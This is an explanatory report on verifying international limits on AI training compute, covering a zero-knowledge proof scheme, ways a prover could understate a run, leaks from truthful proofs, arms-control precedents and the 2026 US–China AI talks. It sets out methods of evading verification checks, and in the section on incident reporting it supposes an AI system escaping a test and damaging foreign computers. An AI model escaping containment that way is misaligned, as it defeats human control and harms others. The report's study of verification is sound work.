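2. Before training, the prover publishes a hash that combines the hash of the specification with the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial weights. It also commits to any limit it promises to respect, such as a maximum number of operations.
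3. The verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The prover runs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the specification.
4. During training, the chips hash six arrays of intermediate results per layer at every step. The prover publishes the Merkle roots in a chain, where each entry includes a hash of the one before, so it can't alter an old entry without changing all the later ones.
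5. Network taps hash the traffic between the servers.
6. At the end, the verifier signs the last entry in the chain. It then reveals a random number that it had committed to before training began. This number determines which steps, layers and entries the prover has to prove.
7. The prover loads its stored weights, repeats the chosen steps on its own chips, and gives the results to a checking program. The program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that proves that a public program ran correctly on secret data.
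8. The verifier receives a proof of about 200 kilobytes and compares it with the published hashes.

Step 5 is essential because the prover makes all the other records. Without a separate record of the traffic, the prover could publish consistent hashes for a calculation its chips never ran. The verifier would prefer taps that it owns. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also describe a quicker but weaker option, in which programmable network cards sign the hashes. With those cards, the verifier would again have to trust a manufacturer.

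Unlike in the sealed room, the prover can repeat the work on any machine, because the checking program would reject a wrong result. The verifier has to trust only that program, which is public, and the mathematics of the proof.

### Checking the rounding as well

The checking program works directly on floating-point numbers, splitting each 16-bit number into a sign, an exponent and a short whole number and using exact arithmetic on the parts. For example, 1.5 is 192/128 and 1.25 is 160/128. To check that their product is 1.875, the program confirms that 192 × 160 is 30,720, and that 30,720 divided by 128 × 128 is 1.875. When it adds the products, it also checks every rounding, in the order the chip used.

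Since Freivalds' algorithm fails when numbers are rounded, the program has to recalculate individual entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that each multiplication and the addition that follows it take about 90 constraints. For 2,048 tokens, one matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, takes about 5.5 × 10^11 multiplications, or 5 × 10^13 constraints. If 1,024 chips each handled a million constraints a second, proving it in full would take about 14 hours.

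The verifier instead picks 4,605 entries of the result at random, which take about seven seconds to prove. If 1 per cent of all the entries were wrong, the probability that the sample would miss every error is only 10^-20, by the same formula as for re-run segments. The sample would probably miss an error in a single entry, but one wrong number is unlikely to help a cheat.

A proof over native floating-point numbers shows what the chips did, including rounding, which no earlier system could do. It also requires training to be repeatable to the last bit.

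### The price of bit-exact training

As with re-execution, a repeated step matches the original exactly only if the chips add their numbers in the same order. In Cankaya's design, an occasional mismatch leads to an investigation, but here it would stop an honest prover from producing a proof, because its repeated step would not match the published hashes.

Training software can fix the order, but it then runs slower. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown with a Llama model of 7 billion weights on eight H100s and found that it grew with the length of the text the model processed at once.

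| Text length in tokens | Ordinary step | Bit-exact step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6 per cent |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9 per cent |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2 per cent |

Most of the slowdown comes from attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. A fixed order makes the step that calculates adjustments to the attention weights 23 to 82 per cent slower. Developers often train on texts longer than 8,192 tokens, so their slowdown could exceed the measured range.

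Large runs raise another difficulty because their developers usually split each layer across the chips in a server, and those chips have to exchange and add up their partial results after every layer. When there is a lot of data, the standard software adds the results in an order that varies. The settings that fix the order reduce the speed of the exchange by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a purpose-built program could avoid the loss, and that even the slower exchange may not matter much because the chips calculate while they exchange data. They have not yet tested either idea on a full run.

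Even with perfect software, accidental hardware faults would remain a problem, as they are for re-execution. At one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, a run of ten million chip-hours would contain 100 to 1,000 errors, and nobody yet has a statistical test that distinguishes them from cheating.

### Proving a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the example agreement's threshold of 10^26. A state that trained such a model would only have to prove that its total was under the limit.

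Suppose the run has 100,000 equal steps of 3.8 × 10^20 operations. The secret specification determines the number of operations in a step. After each step, the checking program adds this number to a running total, and it produces no proof if the total passes the limit. After the last step, the total is 3.8 × 10^25, which is within the limit, so the program produces a proof.

The running total is public in the published design, but the prover could hide it from the verifier with a standard technique called a range proof. It would commit to the total and prove only that the difference between the limit and the total is not negative. In units of 10^20 operations, the limit is 1,000,000, the total is 380,000 and the difference is 620,000. The prover would prove that this difference fits in 20 binary digits, which can represent whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575.

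If the run had taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the difference would be −200,000. In arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime, a negative number becomes a number just below that prime, which is far too large to write in 20 binary digits. The proof would fail, and the verifier still wouldn't see the total. The total is only partly protected, however, because the design also publishes the number of steps.

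To understate a run of 10^26 operations as one of 3.8 × 10^25, the prover would have to hide a factor of about 2.6. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do it:

- Train a model with larger layers than the specification states. The committed weights would then have the wrong shape, and opening one of them should reveal it.
- Train a model with more layers. The published hashes for the last declared layer would not fit the rest of the calculation.
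- Use more data than the prover committed to. With 2.6 times the declared data, more than 60 per cent of the training steps would use uncommitted examples, and opening the input of five random steps would expose this with 99 per cent probability.
- Run more steps. The taps would record more exchanges between servers than the declared number of steps requires.

These checks are much simpler than proving that every part of the training followed the specification, and would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million run. The arguments for them are plausible when the prover hides extra work inside the declared run, but don't cover work the prover did before the run or separately.

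### How firm are the estimates?

The whole scheme is projected to add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. Nobody has built the system, and only the cost of bit-exact training has been measured directly, on a model about a sixtieth of the size.

| Item | Share of a $100 million budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact training | 1.6 to 8.2 per cent | Measured on eight chips |
| Hashing during training | 0.5 to 1.5 per cent | Assumes a faster hashing program than the first version, which adds 1.6 to 3.3 per cent |
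| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1 per cent | Calculated for the last 100 steps |
| Producing the proofs | About 0.3 per cent | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |

The second figure may be too low, judging by one comparable system. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning scheme that commits to intermediate results during training and later re-runs sampled parts in trusted hardware. It slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent. The comparison is rough because the designs differ in several ways, but the slowdown was measured on a working system.

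The cost of the proofs depends on how much the verifier samples. The budget of 0.3 per cent, or $326,000, pays for 10,600 small checks and ten proofs of a full step at about $14,000 each. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, ten random steps would include a false one only about 10 per cent of the time. A sample of 1,000 steps would have about a 0.004 per cent chance of missing every false one, but proving all 1,000 in full would cost $14 million. The small checks help to make up for the low number of full proofs, since each tests a single operation or part of a layer in some other step.

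The price of a full step is probably too low, because it covers only 2,048 tokens, whereas a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 100,000 steps processes about 156 million tokens in each. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't estimate how much more a proof for all of those tokens would cost. They write that their scheme costs about five orders of magnitude less than the estimate by Baker and colleagues, but that compares a proof of samples with a proof of the whole run. At $14,000 a step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

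Storage could also be a bigger problem than the table suggests. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so 100 copies take 81 terabytes. But the verifier reveals its choices only after the run ends, and by then the prover would have deleted all but the last 100 copies. Keeping the weights from every step would take 81,000 terabytes. Instead, the prover could again recreate old weights from occasional checkpoints, or the two sides could audit the run in sections and finish the proofs for each section before the prover deletes its data.

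Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and call three of them critical. One is making attention repeatable without a large loss of speed. Another is working out how the bytes on a network cable correspond to the numbers in the model, which is hard because the cables often carry partial sums in a layout that depends on the software's settings.

The third problem carries the most risk. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model. The first goal is to do this for a model with only a million weights. If this were impossible, the designers would have to rethink the protocol.

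They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months if work on these problems proceeds in parallel. Starting in June 2026, that would be mid-2029. They expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. A treaty would probably have to wait past mid-2029, because a proof of concept is not a system that two hostile governments have tested.

### Training that the design does not cover

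The design covers dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token. Many leading models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a small part of the model chooses which groups of weights, called experts, process each token. The model makes these choices during the calculation, so the prover can't write them into the specification beforehand. The prover would have to commit to every choice and prove that the model made it correctly. Moving tokens to different experts also makes the network traffic harder to predict.

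Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since the model learns from text it has just written. The prover would have to show that each piece of text came from the declared model and a declared random seed, and that the declared rule scored it. If another model did the scoring, that model would need its own proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks a fixed rule can score, such as mathematics problems and code.

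The other two gaps concern the taps. Companies increasingly train a model across several data centres, and the verifier may not be able to monitor every link between them. Network taps also miss the data that chips exchange within a server, so a prover could publish false hashes for that part of the calculation and the verifier would have no separate record to check them against. Nvidia's confidential computing might eventually supply such a record, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that it currently lacks the necessary interface and speed.

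They describe all four as additions that don't require changing the design. This may be right for multiple sites and traffic inside servers, where what's missing is an observer. It is harder to accept for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, because both let the calculation depend on its own results, and nobody has yet proved even the simpler case without that dependence.

Another gap matters more for a limit on compute. The prover commits to its initial weights, but the basic design doesn't prove that they were random. A state could train a model in secret for 8 × 10^25 operations, declare the resulting weights as its starting point, and then prove truthfully that the declared run took 3.8 × 10^25. Shavit's seed rule for initial weights would prevent this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention proving where the initial weights came from as a later upgrade.

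The proof also covers only the declared run. To check that the chips ran no other large job, the verifier would still have to account for the chips' time, as Scher and Thiergart propose.

### Does training compute still track capability?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, used a threshold of 10^26. These rules assume that compute is a reasonable guide to what a model can do. Baker and colleagues note that small differences in training compute tend to go with small differences in performance, but only if everything else is equal.

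A model trained with more compute is not always more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier that year. It attributed this to OpenAI moving its effort from pre-training towards reinforcement learning, where additional compute was bringing larger gains. Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary, but a treaty that ranked the two models by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

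Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link in a different way. A dense model with a trillion weights needs 6 × 10^12 operations for each token of training text, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. Kimi K2 also has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so it needs about a thirtieth as many operations. A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore allow it to train on about thirty times as many tokens as the dense model, although the two would not be equally capable after the same training.

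A limit on total compute still restricts what a state can do with its current methods. As those methods improve, the same number of operations produces a stronger model, so the two sides would have to lower the threshold from time to time. They would also have to count compute used outside pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose pre-training partly because it is still the largest single use of training compute, but they acknowledge that reinforcement learning is increasingly important for the most capable models.

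The method could also enforce promises about things other than the number of operations. A prover could commit to a run without any reinforcement learning, or prove that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags less than an agreed share of the training data. The proof covers only the declared run, so the prover could still copy the finished weights to another building and continue training there.

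## What a truthful answer still tells the rival

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof discloses the statement it proves. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and drafts an assessment of whether the employee is fit for work. A proof could convince the employer that the assessment follows from the records without revealing them. But the employer still reads the assessment, and a finding of "unfit" may be what the employee most wanted to hide.

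How much a verifier learns from an answer depends on what it expected. Information theory measures this in bits, and an answer that the verifier thought had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. If Washington was 90 per cent sure that a Chinese training run was under the limit, a proof of this adds only 0.15 bits, while a failure to produce one adds 3.3. A state that everyone expects to comply therefore reveals little by proving that it does. But the number of bits does not show what the information is about, which depends on the rule.

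### What each rule gives away

A limit on training compute is only one rule that a verifier might check. Scher and Thiergart consider data centres that are allowed to answer users' requests (inference) but not to train models. Cankaya wants to be able to check that a state runs only approved models and doesn't use them for banned purposes. In the table, a yes means the prover keeps the rule.

| Rule | What a yes reveals | What a no reveals | What stays hidden |
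|---|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10^26 operations | The declared chips have produced no model above that size | A larger run exists | The exact total, the design, the data and the purpose |
| Inference only at this site | Any large training run happens elsewhere | The site may be training models | Which models run there, and for whom |
| Approved models only | Users of the monitored chips have nothing beyond the list | Somebody is running an unlisted model | Who uses which approved model, and how |
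| No banned uses | The checks found no sign of them | Somebody broke the ban, and roughly when and where | All permitted uses, including military ones |

A yes on compute tells the rival that the prover's declared runs stayed within the limit, but not by how much. A rival whose own largest run took 9 × 10^25 operations would learn that the prover's largest declared run was at most 11 per cent bigger. The example agreement deliberately discloses more, because it requires a state to announce a run above the threshold. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) regards advance warning as a weaker bargain than a cap but still useful, since it makes surprises less harmful while both sides continue developing AI. He adds that a state which expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to give the warning.

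The inference-only rule can reveal by elimination where training happens. If a state has six large data centres and proves that five of them only answer requests, any large declared run must be in the sixth. A rival that wanted to sabotage the run would know which building to attack.

The approved-models rule probably reveals the most. Cankaya suggests that a model might have to pass a standard set of tests to get on the list, and that the rule should cover models a developer uses only internally. If the armed forces had no exemption, the rival would learn that they could run nothing better than the listed models on monitored chips, and it might have seen those models' test results. An exemption would hide this, but the prover would have to mark its military work so that the checks could skip it. The amount of marked work would show how heavily the armed forces rely on AI.

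When a limit bans certain uses of AI, a failed check is the riskier result to reveal. Cankaya's evidence links each run of a model to a time and a group of machines, and a failed check could point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If the ban covered covert influence campaigns, a rival already investigating one could compare the time of the suspicious run with its own records.

Baker and colleagues also consider rules based on test results, such as a requirement that a model score below some level on a test of dangerous abilities. If the test measured skill at cyberattacks, the rival would learn from a yes that the model was a weak weapon, and from a no that it might be a strong one.

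### Finding a secret total with ten questions

Suppose the verifier could choose a new threshold each time it asked about a finished training run, and the prover answered every question truthfully with a perfect proof. If the verifier knows that the run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations, its best method is to choose each threshold so that it halves the remaining range. Because the range spans a factor of 100, the halving is done on a logarithmic scale, so the first threshold is 10^26.

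The table shows the search for a run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the reported total for Llama 3.1 405B. All figures are in units of 10^25.

| Question | Is the total above this? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 3.162 | Yes | 3.162 to 10 |
| 3 | 5.623 | No | 3.162 to 5.623 |
| 4 | 4.217 | No | 3.162 to 4.217 |
| 5 | 3.652 | Yes | 3.652 to 4.217 |
| 6 | 3.924 | No | 3.652 to 3.924 |
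| 7 | 3.786 | Yes | 3.786 to 3.924 |
| 8 | 3.854 | No | 3.786 to 3.854 |
| 9 | 3.820 | No | 3.786 to 3.820 |
| 10 | 3.803 | No | 3.786 to 3.803 |

After n answers, the upper end of the range is 100^(1/2^n) times the lower end. For ten answers this ratio is 1.0045, so the two ends differ by less than half a per cent. None of the ten proofs leaked anything beyond its own statement, but the verifier found the total to within that margin by choosing the statements.

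Repeating a fixed question about a finished run reveals nothing new, but asking it every day while a run is under way can reveal more. Suppose a state has given notice of a run above 10^26 operations, and the rival knows when the run began and that the site has 100,000 H100s. Each day the verifier asks whether the total has passed 10^26. If it passes on day 29, the chips are averaging about 40 per cent of their peak speed, and if it passes on day 23, about 50 per cent. The rival has learned how well the prover's engineers use their chips, which the treaty was not meant to reveal.

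Large secrets are much safer from this kind of questioning. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A verifier who got a thousand yes-or-no answers a day would need about 44 million years to collect them all. The secrets at risk are short, such as a total, a date, or whether a particular agency uses a model.

### Fixing the questions and rationing the answers

The agreement therefore has to specify the question, the threshold and when the question can be asked, and limit the number of answers. Cankaya's design does some of this. The two sides agree on the form of every disclosure beforehand, and the small trusted computers in the sealed room could check that both sides had signed a program before running it.

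But Cankaya's design also lets the verifier recheck old records with new programs, and each new program can reveal more about an old run. The prover could refuse to sign a program that would reveal too much, but it could also refuse one that would expose a violation. One compromise would be to apply a new threshold only to runs that start after both sides adopt it. This would prevent a slow version of the ten-question search, in which the verifier proposes a slightly different limit every year and asks for new proofs about the same runs.

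States have tried to ration inspections before. Daley recounts that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

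The prover also needs to see every answer that goes out, as it does in Cankaya's design. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) similarly argues that when commercial AI services process private data in secure hardware, users should be able to inspect each disclosure. The outputs may reveal more than intended even when the provider limits them in advance.

### Signals outside the proof

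A zero-knowledge proof limits only what its own messages reveal. An H100 and its share of the server draw about a kilowatt or more, so a site that draws 100 megawatts holds at most about 100,000 H100s. A rival can make this estimate from satellite images and power lines without any treaty. Once the rival also has proof that the site trained no large model, it can conclude that the chips are answering users or running many smaller experiments.

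Daley expects such combinations to reveal a good deal. A series of attestations might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts could combine these with data on hiring, publications and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model is due. These scenarios are plausible but untested, since no such regime exists. But the prover also has to consider what better AI systems could later infer from stored data.

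An inspector's visit shows that a site is important and brings foreigners close to its staff and its other work. Coe and Vaynman describe how the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

Timing can also leak information. If an answer takes much longer than usual, the verifier may guess that the check involved more data. Sending answers at fixed times, or after random delays as Cankaya proposes, hides most of this.

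The deliberate faults that can carry a bit out of Cankaya's sealed room are harder to eliminate, and the agreed limit on them may have to be stricter than one bit per fault suggests. If the limit is one fault in 300 checks, the verifier's computer could spoil any one verdict or none. Its choice among these 301 options can carry about eight bits if it remembers what it saw in earlier checks, so the two sides would want to erase its memory between checks.

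### Why openness can prevent an agreement

Coe and Vaynman use a mathematical model to explain when such leaks make an agreement impossible. One state can arm in secret, and another can monitor it. The monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

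Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, G is the gain from arming successfully, and k is the cost of trying. In the model, a successful attempt becomes visible, so the cheater loses the reward then too. If λ is 0.1, S is 20, G is 100 and k is 1, the condition becomes 2 + 18τ ≥ 9, which holds if τ is at least about 39 per cent.

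The security requirement sets an upper limit on openness. More openness raises the chance of detection, but it may also expose weaknesses, until the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting them than from keeping the agreement. Suppose this happens once the chance of detection exceeds 60 per cent. Any level of openness that gives a chance between 39 and 60 per cent would then support a deal. If the limit were 30 per cent, no level would, because a deal needs at least a 39 per cent chance of detection.

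When monitoring exposes nothing of military value, there is no upper limit, and the model predicts that the states will always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. This result assumes monitoring never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman think a few false alarms wouldn't change much but many would make a deal harder, which matters for AI checks that flag hardware faults as cheating.

Their cases support the argument, though none isolates the effect of a technique. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden the programmes and also protected him from assassination.

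Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that if France learned how low the stocks were, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles (INF) is the most encouraging case. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. It later proposed placing a sensor at a single missile factory to show whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. This eased American fears about secrecy, which was part of the reason for the agreement. Soviet leaders had also decided that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence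 than to protect security.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) consider two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that agreements were hardest to reach when military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish and the technology was widely used.

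They call this combination the "dead zone". Satellite technology is an example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1970s satellites served many military and commercial purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and states have accepted intrusive inspections.

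Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. They argue that inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings to tell whether it is military or civilian, and that states would refuse because the same algorithms could reveal other military or commercial secrets. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, so this prediction extends their theory.

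Their argument applies more strongly to some rules than to others. A limit on training compute covers every large run, whatever its purpose, so the verifier doesn't need to tell military from civilian work. Daley places large AI clusters between missiles in fixed silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, which is not. A cluster is a big building with a large power supply, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Rules against particular uses are much closer to the dead zone because the verifier has to know what each request was for.

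### Do these techniques remove the trade-off?

The argument that these tools can remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and revealing capabilities follows from Coe and Vaynman's own model. They suggest that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state complied. In practice, states fear that the third party will be biased or that spies will penetrate it. A zero-knowledge proof could do the same job without any staff for a rival to recruit. Britain, for example, could have proved that its stocks were below an agreed ceiling without showing that they were nearly empty. The rival would still learn that the state is complying, but it joined the agreement to find that out.

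Daley makes the best case that the trade-off can be shifted but not removed. A state that fears what a rival might infer provides less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which bring back the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't end the cycle, because it makes both detection and spying easier. A proof can limit what its own messages reveal, but governments still have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

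Daley would slow the cycle by requiring "filterability", meaning that monitoring channels separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and that the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do this against a hostile state.

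Each argument holds for different secrets. A working proof would come close to removing the trade-off for weights, designs and training data at a declared site, because even thousands of yes-or-no answers would reveal almost nothing about them. It would do much less to hide where a state trains its AI, how much computing power it has, or the limits of its military AI, because a rival could infer these from the agreed answers and its own observations.

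The techniques also don't help with a claim about a whole country. To show that it had no banned weapons anywhere, Iraq would have had to open the places where its ruler was most vulnerable. A state that wanted to prove it had no hidden data centre might likewise be asked to open its military bases, and proofs from its declared sites would not reduce the access needed.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess. Under a ban on AI-run attacks against power grids, for example, each side could watch its own grid without anyone having to inspect a model. But the victim could respond only after an attack, and would still have to establish who was responsible.

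## The US–China talks of 2026

In 2026 the United States and China took roughly the approach that Vaynman and Volpe suggest. Their leaders reportedly accepted only one limit on AI, which covers how armed forces use it and leaves both sides free to build what they like. The two countries also set up an official dialogue and agreed to warn each other about serious accidents. Neither government has announced a way to verify any of these commitments.

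### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. The first meeting was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and a commentary from Fudan University (2026) credits it with giving AI a more practical place in talks between the two countries. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

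Both governments announced the dialogue after Xi's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. The White House published its list of results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical. The countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and will open a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI.

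The Chinese list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders wanted to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI (The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026).

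Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a fuller arrangement. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists, and the two sides would review each incident together afterwards.

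In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that he also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences.

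The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military AI.

The account of the military understanding comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he gave a wider version, in which humans would be involved in any military decision that AI makes. These would be very different rules, since an air-defence system that picks its own targets might comply with the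 first but not the second.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), found no details of what these would be. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

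In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper published by Sandia, proposed building on that agreement with official talks on military AI in general. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of weapon, but it has less standing because the only record of it is one official's account.

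### What could anyone check?

The published passages on AI don't mention verification, and none of them sets a limit that a verifier could measure. The techniques in the earlier sections could still help verify some of the commitments if the two sides made those commitments more precise.

| Commitment | Source | What a check would need | Could the techniques help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a dialogue on AI | Both governments, September | Nothing, since both sides attend | Not needed |
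| Warn each other of AI incidents | Both governments, September | A definition of an incident, and records of the systems involved | Partly, after the event |
| Compare testing methods | Bessent, November | Nothing, unless a state promises to run the tests | Yes, if testing became a duty |
| Keep AI under human control | Xi, November | An agreed meaning of "control" | Not as worded |
| Involve a human in major military operations | Bessent, November | Access to military command systems | Very little |

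Hashed logs could help show how promptly a government uses the incident channel. If an AI system in one country escapes from a test and damages computers in the other, the victim will usually find out that something happened, but not how long the other government knew about it. If the laboratory had been giving the verifier a hash of its logs every day, it could later reveal the relevant pages to be checked against those hashes. A log entry from 3 March and a warning from 20 March would show a delay of 17 days. This check would miss an incident that the laboratory left out of its logs, unless network taps had recorded it separately.

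A requirement to test models before release would suit the techniques better. In the pilot with Google's model, an institute in another country tested the model on secret questions without being able to see its weights. Rival states could in principle do the same, but one of them would have to trust the other's chips.

The military understanding is the hardest to check. A cryptographic signature could show that an officer's key approved an order before a weapon fired, but not whether the officer had time to think about it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what a machine recommends. Every order would then carry a genuine human signature, but the rule would have achieved nothing. Verification would also require a state to let its rival examine the systems it would use to fight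 a war, and the state could keep a second system hidden.

Such a promise can still be worth making. Each government has its own reasons to stop machines from starting a war, so it gains less from cheating than it would under a limit on training. But a promise that rests on self-interest gives no practice in verification, and the published results include no commitment on the size of training runs. The two sides could choose to use the incident channel for the notices that the example agreement requires.

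### A paper by scholars from both countries

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, published a paper on the missing subject, verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) has twelve authors, including Wang Dong of Peking University, Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments.

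The paper starts from past cooperation between the two countries, then discusses how to turn a general aim into a concrete claim that somebody can check. The Shenzhen texts show why this step matters. "AI should remain under human control" is a general aim, while a checkable claim would be "no training run at this site used more than 10^26 operations" or "this laboratory ran the agreed tests on this model before release".

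Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches to checking such claims, which they regard as complementary:

- **Oversight-based verification.** On a natural reading of the label, this covers people and institutions, such as inspectors, auditors, interviews and rules for reporting.
- **Proof-based verification.** Zero-knowledge proofs and cryptographic commitments would belong here, since the verifier relies on mathematics instead of on a person's word.
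- **Infrastructure-based verification.** Chips that sign records, network taps and sealed rooms for re-running work would fit this label.

Several techniques belong to more than one group. The proof scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues needs taps to record what the chips did, and inspectors must confirm that no cable bypasses the taps. A treaty that adopted only one of the three approaches would therefore be weak, which supports the view that they are complementary.

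Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research that both trust. They don't claim the tools are ready. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding arrangements that both sides accept will take more research, more testing, and contact with officials and companies.

Joint research would be easier to start for AI than it was for warheads. Britain and Norway had to build a mock bomb because Britain couldn't show Norway a real one. American and Chinese engineers can download the same open model, train it on ordinary chips and try to cheat each other's checks without revealing sensitive information. Export controls would limit which chips and designs they could share, and a method that works on a small open model may fail on a large secret one. They would still learn how often honest work fails a check.

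The paper's authorship may matter as much as its content. Chinese and Western scholars have put their names to the same list of approaches, which gives officials something to discuss that neither government wrote and that commits neither to anything. By contrast, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI have outlined an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust one another. The official record contains nothing close to such an agreement.

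### Access, sovereignty and chips

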